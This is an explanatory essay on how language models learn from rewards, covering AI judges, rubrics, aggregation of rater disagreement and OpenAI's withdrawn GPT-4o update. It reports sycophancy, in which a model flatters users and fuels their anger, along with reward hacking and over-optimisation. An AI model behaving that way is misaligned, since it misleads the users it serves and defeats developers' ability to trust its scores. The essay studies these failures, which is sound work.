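|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
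| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning with checkers (step 2) restored much of the mathematical ability that the model had lost in step 1, a loss that Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples in that step. Step 2 barely improved instruction following and slightly lowered the score on general requests, and both improved mainly in the other steps. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, which suggests that making the model pleasant to read may have reduced its mathematical ability somewhat.

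R1's jump on ArenaHard in the last step may only partly reflect greater helpfulness, because its training may also have fitted it to this kind of AI judge. A version of GPT-4 judges ArenaHard. To train its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare replies using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 was therefore trained on one AI judge's preferences and then scored by another with much the same instructions.

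DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in these rewards to raise their scores, which researchers call reward hacking. It also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training.

### Models as judges

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made the idea of replacing raters with a model well known. The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful replies using a short list of written principles, called a "constitution", instead of human labels for harm. The model criticised and revised its own replies using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of replies, and the researchers trained the assistant on those choices instead of human ones. People still judged which replies were helpful.

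Besides reducing cost, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of giving evasive answers, and they wanted outsiders to be able to see the principles. When they changed their minds about what the model should do, they could edit the principles without collecting new labels.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback on three text generation tasks. Human evaluators preferred the two resulting models at similar rates. AI feedback worked even when the AI judge was the same size as the model being trained, or was the same model that training started from. Using the judge's scores directly as rewards during training worked better than first training a separate reward model on its choices.

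A model can improve using its own judgments because recognising a good reply is often easier than consistently writing one. But these judgments contain no new information about people, so they won't correct a model that is wrong about what people want. The result also shows only that the two models were about equally popular overall, and they could have won with different people or on different requests.

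A little statistics shows what changes when a model does the judging. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats the reward as a hidden utility that developers estimate from people's choices. With an AI judge, the choices come from the judge, so the estimate is of the judge's utility. If Q is the chance that the judge picks reply A over reply B, the Bradley–Terry model gives

```
r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log( Q / (1 − Q) )
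```

In the example of the missed engagement party, suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer a reply with a draft apology to one that calls the sister oversensitive, but the judge picks the apology only 45 per cent of the time. The apology would score 0.41 higher than the other reply based on people's choices, but 0.20 lower based on the judge's. Collecting a million judgments would only estimate the 45 per cent very precisely, and training would still steer the model towards the reply that most people like less.

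To guard against some familiar biases, DeepSeek ran its judge on each pair four times with the replies in random order, discarded pairs with similar scores, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing replies. These precautions work only against known biases.

Developers often justify an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, but the overall rate can hide poor agreement with some groups or on some subjects. Suppose four-fifths of the raters belong to one group, and the judge agrees with 88 per cent of their choices but only 48 per cent of everyone else's. Its overall agreement is 80 per cent, although for the smaller group it does no better than chance. Similarly, a judge might match people closely on which summary is clearer but poorly on which reply about abortion is fair. If few of the test questions are about abortion, the poor agreement will barely lower the average. For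 contested subjects, the useful figures are the agreement rates for each group and each subject.

Human raters are biased too, so an AI judge doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. But a single judge applies the same bias to every reply, while a group of raters has a variety of biases, some of which cancel out.

### Who writes the rubric

A developer can narrow the judge's job by giving it a rubric. For the reply about the sister, one might read:

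- acknowledges that the user feels guilty (2 points)
- suggests wording for an apology (2 points)
- doesn't blame the sister (3 points)
- stays under 150 words (1 point)

The judge marks each item yes or no, and the total is the reward. A cold but practical reply would get 6 out of 8, and the developer could see where it lost two points. This makes the reward easier to inspect than a bare preference. But whoever wrote the rubric decided that sparing the sister blame matters more than comforting the user, and the model will apply that decision to every family that asks.

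Developers write some of these standards themselves, as Bai and colleagues did with their constitution. The prompt DeepSeek used for its judge is also a kind of rubric. It instructed the judge to favor relevant, concise replies and, when a request was ambiguous, to prefer a clarifying question to an answer based on assumptions. The same rule applied to everyone. It seems sensible for a request to fix some code, but someone who has just described a family quarrel may not want to be questioned.

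Models can also write the rubrics. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the stronger model played the expert and wrote rubrics for the weaker grader. It based each one on ten samples of the trained model's writing, along with its own assessments of them and the grader's. For short stories, the researchers repeated this 20 times and kept the three grading prompts whose scores most closely tracked the expert's on 800 other samples.

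Rubrics that followed the expert more closely at the start usually led to better stories in the end. Revising them hardly helped after the first round, and writing separate rubrics for each story topic helped very little. A rubric can list only the faults that its writer has seen or imagined, and a model trained on it long enough tends to produce faults that it doesn't list.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

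OpenAI used clicks from users to help train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Clicks seem to avoid the problem of a judge that misunderstands people, because users are judging for themselves. The update was nonetheless sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

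Two days after the release, the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version took about another day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means a reply went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its early assessment, the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from clicks.

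Part of the problem with clicks is their timing. Someone who asks about her sister and is told that the sister is being unreasonable can click thumbs-up within seconds. She learns whether the advice was any good only after acting on it, when the click has already counted. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the episode, that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It also accepted that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

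Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test and trial results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update was good at winning users' approval.

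OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. OpenAI was therefore partly correcting for one kind of human feedback with another, from people who had spent time with the model and knew what to look for.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

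Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a slight taste for agreement into something much stronger. They consider requests that contain a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Their result is

```
change in share that agree = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z
```

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) over those replies, m₀ is the same average over the replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. If m₁ is larger than m₀, training makes the model agree more often.

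Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds. The starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction in 60 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because agreement sounds kinder. An agreeing reply then scores 0.41 higher than a correction.

| Stage | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| λ = 1 | 39% |
| λ = 0.25 | 68% |
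| λ = 0.1 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes the model less when p is close to 0 or 1. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first would agree about 5 per cent of the time after training with λ = 0.25.

Adding requests from both sides of an argument doesn't remove the bias towards agreeing with users. If raters like to see users' views confirmed, they will reward agreement with a believer in one request and with a sceptic in the next. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement whatever the user thinks.

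However, a few strong judgments can outweigh many weak ones. The outcome depends on the average log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), over comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, where P is the chance that raters pick the agreeing reply. Say that in nine of ten such comparisons, 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement, which adds 0.41 each time. In the tenth, agreeing would be dangerous, and 99 per cent prefer the correction, which subtracts 4.6. The total slightly favours correction, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

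Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the endorsements scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of them.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. This result is more convincing than the first test's because the researchers no longer instructed the model to agree or disagree.

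The analysis also suggests why clicks might be worse than paid ratings. Raters may favour agreement because they share the user's mistake, and a user who rates replies to her own question always shares it, while a stranger may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the person who asked will produce more sycophancy, though they haven't tested this.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

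```
penalty = max( 0, λ · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )
```

For the belief about antibiotics, the penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and brings the model back to agreeing 30 per cent of the time. But using the penalty requires a detector that can recognise both a false belief and a reply that endorses it. This is difficult because people often imply their beliefs, and a reply can endorse one through what it leaves out. The detector is also another judge whose mistakes the model can learn to exploit. Some questions, such as whether the sister is overreacting, can't be settled by checking a list of facts.

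Shapira and colleagues think their findings support using feedback from rules or models, which might avoid inheriting raters' biases. That is plausible for a checker that compares responses with a known answer, but an AI judge trained on human ratings could easily share the raters' bias towards agreement.

### When a higher score means a worse model

The gap between a score and what it is meant to measure tends to widen as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. They could also score the policies with the large model at any time, so they could see when those scores stopped improving.

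If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, the large model's score for reinforcement learning followed

```
R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d )
```

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, quality peaks at a divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55, while the score that the policy trains on may still be rising. For best-of-N, the curve had β·d in place of β·log d. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, allowed a higher peak.

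This result was important because it made over-optimisation look regular enough to predict. But in Ye and Benton's later experiments, models over-optimised within a few hundred steps, the exact point varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers found the damage difficult to reverse. A developer can't calculate the safe stopping point from a general formula, so someone with better judgment than the reward model has to look at the current output.

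The analysis by Shapira and colleagues helps to explain the sudden turns. Suppose every reply that corrects the user scores 1 and every reply that agrees scores 0, except that one agreeing reply in a hundred triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 5. Correction still scores much higher on average. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, training with λ = 1 reduces this to 28 per cent. Stronger training, with λ = 0.5, raises it to 93 per cent, because exp(reward/λ) gives the rare reply so much weight. A developer who tested only the gentler training would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

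### The case for learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human raters are an obstacle, because a model can never discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. If an expert marks a proposed experiment as unpromising, the model learns to avoid it, even if it would have worked.

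Games provide good evidence for this argument. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. A human expert marking each move might have discouraged some of those strategies. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly written by people, and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks each step. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Formal proofs also overcome the difficulty that led DeepSeek to leave proofs out, provided someone can state the problem in the formal language.

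Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on human reasoning inherits the errors in that reasoning. If developers had trained a model on the best thinking of a thousand years ago, it might have explained physical events in religious terms, and raters of the time would have approved. People overcame such ideas by testing them against the world. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that supplying a machine with what people already know doesn't show how it could learn for itself.

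They propose replacing prejudgement with grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the model acts. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. They would still use feedback from people. If a model suggests a cake recipe, the user can report whether the cake tasted good, which is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

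They also anticipate the objection that no single measurement captures what people want. In their design, a neural network chooses and combines measurements to suit each user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

The argument is a little weaker when raters compare answers, since they can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. This raises the limit from what people can produce to what they can recognise. There is still little reason to accept that limit for a science or engineering problem with a reliable test.

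### Tasks without a checker

It is less clear what a grounded reward for advice about the sister would be. Rewarding the model when the sister gets back in touch could favor manipulative messages, which might work faster than honest ones. It would also discourage the model from telling someone to stay away from a relative who hurts them. The user could instead report a few months later whether the advice had helped. That would be much better than an instant click, but it is still a human judgment, and the user will never know what would have happened if she had said something else.

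Learning also depends on repeated attempts. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each maths problem, and its training signal came from comparing them. A user who wants to apologise to a sister can't send her 16 different apologies and compare the results. A model could pool the experience of many users, but their families differ, the outcomes arrive weeks later, and some users would have to receive bad advice before the model could learn to avoid it.

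Physical measurements have the opposite problem, since they are easy to collect but easy to satisfy in the wrong way. A reward for a lower resting heart rate, for example, could be satisfied by giving people heart medicine they don't need. Silver and Sutton answer that the user's feedback would correct such a reward. This relies on users noticing the fault and objecting to it, but many people who used the April version of GPT-4o seem to have liked that version. Silver and Sutton also include "likes" in their list of possible grounded signals.

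The strongest part of their case is that feedback given after the consequences are known should usually be better than a guess made beforehand. OpenAI drew a similar lesson when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But this is a reason to ask people later, and it doesn't show that developers can stop asking. For many everyday requests, the consequences are slow to appear, private or impossible to measure without asking someone how things turned out.

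DeepSeek's developers expect reinforcement learning to surpass people at any task with a reliable checker, but they say a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they had human annotators create examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

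## What happens to disagreement when many judgments become one reward

People who compare the same two replies often choose differently. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis that found disagreement in more than 30 per cent of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public collections of comparisons. Standard RLHF still fits a single reward model to everyone's choices. Whether this is unfair to the raters whose choices the model doesn't reflect depends partly on why they disagreed.

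### Why raters disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the message about the missed engagement party. Reply A drafts a written apology and reply B suggests a phone call. Sixty people choose A and forty choose B. Several quite different situations could produce this result:

- Everyone slightly prefers A, but many people skim the replies or click the wrong button.
- Most people have no view until someone asks, and then go by whatever catches their eye.
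- Sixty people think a written apology is considerate, forty think it is cowardly, and all of them would say the same tomorrow.

Suppose most people choose answer A, but forty choose B. The record of choices is the same whether the split comes from mistakes or from sincere disagreement. If it comes from mistakes, a developer should train the model to choose A every time, because a majority vote filters out errors. If people sincerely disagree, the same training overrules the forty who prefer B.

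Xu and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from real ambiguity or differing values. An analysis they cite attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error.

But an answer can be free of mistakes and still not express a settled preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of survey research on this problem. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times often barely correlated, which suggests that many had no opinion to report.

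Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a collection of ratings by people from many countries. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these cases. One rater scored the greeting "Hello" and its stock reply three times, giving 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

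They call the first case a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to prefer. The second is a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. Of 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to the same exchange, they classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions describe only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common either kind is among ratings in general.

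Inconsistent raters can also bias the average. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. Doing so would also exclude some people whose views are real but unsettled.

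Repeating a question doesn't show whether raters understand it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both can answer consistently. A developer could fix this by writing clearer instructions.

### When experts disagree

Experts don't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed marking guide, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

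The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error. By the usual convention, a value below 0.40 is poor.

| Quality | One psychiatrist's rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
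| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| All eight qualities pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most over replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about ADHD. A developer would hope for the most agreement on the first group, where errors could be fatal.

Interviews explained some of the pattern. "Boundaries" meant how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of a language model. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2, so averaging their scores gives those 163 replies a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was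 right.

Three raters are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. The low figures also partly reflect how strict each rater was. A psychiatrist who marks every reply one point lower than a colleague still ranks the replies in the same order, and only the order matters when RLHF learns from comparisons. The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more often if they had chosen between pairs. But if one reply reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and the other recommended a doctor, the two views of boundaries could easily lead to opposite choices, and recruiting more psychiatrists would not settle which is right.

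### How a 60 per cent majority becomes 98 per cent

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits this gap in reward:

```
r(A) − r(B) = log( 0.6 / 0.4 ) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41
```

Training then multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/λ), so the odds of A against B become

```
π(A) / π(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · 1.5^(1/λ)
```

where λ is the price of moving away from the starting model. The table shows how often the trained model gives reply A if it started out giving A and B equally often.

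| Raters who prefer A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, with two outcomes, a reply's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by p^(1/λ), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They report that developers usually choose a λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. At λ = 0.01, even a reply preferred by 51 per cent of raters makes up nearly all of the model's output.

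Real training may not reach these figures, and A will be less common if the starting model strongly favours B. The formula also considers only these two replies, although a third could suggest a call and offer a draft apology in case the sister doesn't answer. But when people want incompatible things, this mechanism gives the majority a share of the replies far larger than its share of the people. It turns a mild preference for agreement into sycophancy for the same reason.

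### Losing the strength of a preference

A comparison also leaves out how much each person cares. Suppose that 60 per cent of people gain 1 unit of well-being if the model gives reply A instead of B, while the other 40 per cent lose 5. On average, switching from B to A changes well-being by

```
0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4
```

If everyone chooses the reply that is better for them, A still wins 60 to 40 and gets a reward 0.41 higher. Now suppose the majority gains 5 from A and the minority loses 1. A then raises average well-being by 2.6, but everyone's choices stay the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method of learning from them can always rank options by average benefit.

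They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users find this slightly more convenient, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

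People's hesitation can restore some of the missing information. If each person chooses with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model describes, someone with 1 unit at stake picks the better reply 73 per cent of the time, and someone with 5 units at stake does so more than 99 per cent of the time. In the first example, A would then get only 44 per cent of the choices and lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons recover the right order if the differences between people behave like the same random noise for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because people's interests differ sharply on that one subject. Hesitation also reveals little about the size of large stakes, since someone with 50 units at stake chooses almost exactly as someone with 5 does.

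Asking people for scores could help more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's actual utilities, meaning how good each option is for them, recovers their average. But developers can't observe utilities directly, and a score of 2 from a strict psychiatrist may express the same opinion as a 4 from a lenient one. People who know that strong feelings count for more also have a reason to exaggerate.

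### Reward learning as an election

When there are more than two possible replies, learning a reward from pooled comparisons works like a voting system called the Borda count. A reply's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks replies in the same order as their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random.

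This can produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose raters rank three ways to make up with the sister as follows:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Written apology | Phone call | Waiting |
| 40% | Phone call | Waiting | Written apology |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer the written apology to each alternative, so its Borda score is 0.6. Forty per cent prefer the phone call to the apology, and all of them prefer it to waiting, so the call's average is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores the call highest, although a majority of raters would choose the apology over anything else.

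Many people would think this a good result, because everyone ranks the call first or second and a large minority ranks the apology last. Pooling, then, doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. But the outcome can depend on which other replies raters happened to see. If the developer had never asked about waiting, the apology would have won.

Raters can also gain by lying. If just over a third of the apology's supporters claimed to prefer waiting over a phone call, the call's score would fall below 0.6 and the apology would win. A paid rater who sees a few isolated pairs is unlikely to try this, but an organised group of users with a thumbs-down button might.

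The Borda count also shows why strength of feeling disappears. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's score equals its average percentile in people's private rankings. A low-income student can rank advice about the Pell Grant above every other reply, but she can't rank it higher than first, however much depends on it. The researchers add that ignoring strength of feeling could be good or bad, since giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

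### What happens to a smaller group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward can't align a model with groups whose preferences differ. They compare a group's expected reward under the shared model with its expected reward under a model trained for that group alone. Under their assumptions, the shortfall has a lower bound that rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

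No single model can be best for two groups that want opposite things, however developers train it, so what they call an impossibility result is less damning than it sounds. The useful part is the link between a group's size and how badly the model serves that group.

Their experiments suggest that the effect can be large. They used GPT-4 to imitate raters from two groups with different tastes, then trained one reward model on a mixture of both groups' choices. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

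| Size of the two groups | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When one group was only twice as large as the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences no better than chance. At 10 to 1, it was wrong more often than right, so training a model on its scores would tend to move that model away from what the smaller group wanted. Real groups overlap more than simulated ones, and their members don't all follow the same prompt, so the problem may be less severe in practice.

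### Ways to preserve the split

The remedies differ mainly in what information they need about the raters. Slocum and colleagues need none. They start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs at once, which becomes clear when it is written as

```
λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = λ · cross-entropy( π, π₀ ) − λ · entropy( π )
```

The cross-entropy term keeps the model's replies close to what the starting model would write. The entropy term rewards variety. Because both have the same weight, a developer who lowers λ to let the reward have more influence also gives up variety. Slocum and colleagues keep λ for the cross-entropy and give the entropy its own weight, α. The solution becomes

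```
π(y | x)  ∝  π₀(y | x)^(λ/α) · exp( r(x, y) / α )
```

If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A, training with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2 leads it to give A 88 per cent of the time instead of 98.3 per cent. With α = 1, it gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, but high temperatures soon produce nonsense. The new method gave a better balance of quality and variety on all nine combinations of measures they tried. With it, the model also solved more of the hardest maths problems when given 128 attempts at each, although standard training did best on easy and medium problems.

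Quality fell when α was high, and the best results came from settings well short of matching the raters' split. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of the training data, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement was noise. A model that reproduces the raters' disagreements in proportion also reproduces their mistakes.

Another approach is to train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a small weighted set that reproduces how raters split on each pair of responses. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, reward models with 60 per cent of the total weight should score A higher. The error is the squared difference between the two shares. A single reward model that scores A higher has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on this pair. Adding a second model that scores B higher, and giving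 the two models weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reduces the error to zero.

The method doesn't require a record of who gave each answer, but it does require several people to judge each pair. It trains one reward model on the observed splits, then trains each additional model on the remaining error. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single all-or-nothing reward could reach, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

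That comparison is slightly generous, because an ordinary reward model can also represent a 60/40 split, as a reward gap of 0.41. But it can't keep two coherent points of view apart, so the minority's view nearly vanishes once training maximises the score. With a calibrated set of rewards, a developer can train a separate language model on each one. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several of the resulting answers, letting each user choose a model, or picking a model at random in proportion to its weight. They did not train these language models, but tested the idea by using each reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from a set of 100.

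The reward models in a calibrated set don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Many different populations could produce the same split of preferences on each pair, so anonymous data can't show which population did.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous data to serve individuals instead. Their *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* concerns simulated control tasks such as driving on a motorway, where one person may want speed and another may want to stay in the right-hand lane. The method has four steps:

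1. A neural network turns each recorded attempt into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, the researchers subtract the rejected attempt's numbers from the preferred one's. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
3. A new user compares a few pairs of attempts. Directions that predict the user's answers well get more weight.
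4. The weighted directions form a personal reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

Kalra and colleagues report that this approach predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier method that needs to know which rater gave each answer, and that it took far fewer resources to train. The policies performed competitively, including for users whose preferences lay outside the original data. The approach is untested on chatbots, and separate reinforcement learning for each user would take a lot of resources for a large language model. Personal rewards also can't determine what a model should do when one answer has to serve everyone. Halpern and colleagues worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers.

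A reward model can also learn to detect disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues train one to predict a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. The predicted ranges were wider on the mixed data, as they should be. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by only two points. Because this method lowers the scores of replies that raters are likely to disagree about, it is better suited to safety than to questions of taste.

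### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a different way to combine groups. They borrow a principle from the theory of social choice, which holds that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. In place of the average reward, training maximises

```
min over groups u of  E[ r_u(x, y) ]  −  λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )
```

where r_u is the reward model for group u. The method first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model in small steps, each time using the reward of the group that is currently doing worst. A developer needs several comparisons from each identified rater and has to decide how many groups to look for.

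In one experiment with simulated raters, GPT-4 judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. When one group outnumbered the other 10 to 1, training with a single reward produced answers that the larger group preferred 55 per cent of the time and the smaller group 45 per cent. With max-min training, the rates were 58 per cent for the larger group and 60 per cent for the smaller. The test used only 50 requests, but the results for two other pairs of groups were in the same direction.

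An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests one possible reason why the larger group lost nothing. In that experiment, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted text with a positive tone and 20 per cent wanted short text. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long text, while max-min training produced text that was both positive and short. The two preferences don't conflict, so ignoring the minority had not helped the majority. Max-min training has a harder task when one group can gain only if another loses.

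It also depends on comparing rewards between groups, which preference comparisons alone can't justify. Suppose the first group scores reply A at 1 and B at 0, while the second scores A at 0 and B at 5. Without the KL penalty, the worst-off group does best if the model gives A five times in six. Now subtract 5 from both of the second group's scores. Its preferences stay the same, because only score differences matter in the Bradley–Terry model, but the best policy is now never to give A. Someone has to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice can decide the outcome.

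*MPO* (2025), a paper on mixing preferences, shows that max-min training is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights at their least favourable values, so it still uses a scalar. Developers also train on a scalar when they train a policy on one member of a calibrated set, use Kalra and colleagues' personal rewards, or use Slocum and colleagues' method, which keeps the single reward and changes only the penalty. Much of the damage to minority views therefore comes from how developers pool people's judgments, and replacing numbers with written comments would not repair it. The format is partly responsible for losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences, but a more detailed number could reduce that loss.

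### Choosing whom to ask

None of these methods can represent people the developer never asked. Xu and colleagues compare collecting preferences to running a survey, and recommend that developers decide which population the model should serve, set quotas for different groups, and recruit raters in several ways. They cite an analysis that found the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were after 2022.

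If developers record raters' backgrounds, they can correct some imbalances afterwards. Suppose low-income students will be half of the college chatbot's users but are only a fifth of its raters. Counting each of their choices four times as heavily as a high-income student's would give the two groups equal influence. The weighted choices still wouldn't show that the Pell Grant matters far more to one group than to the other.

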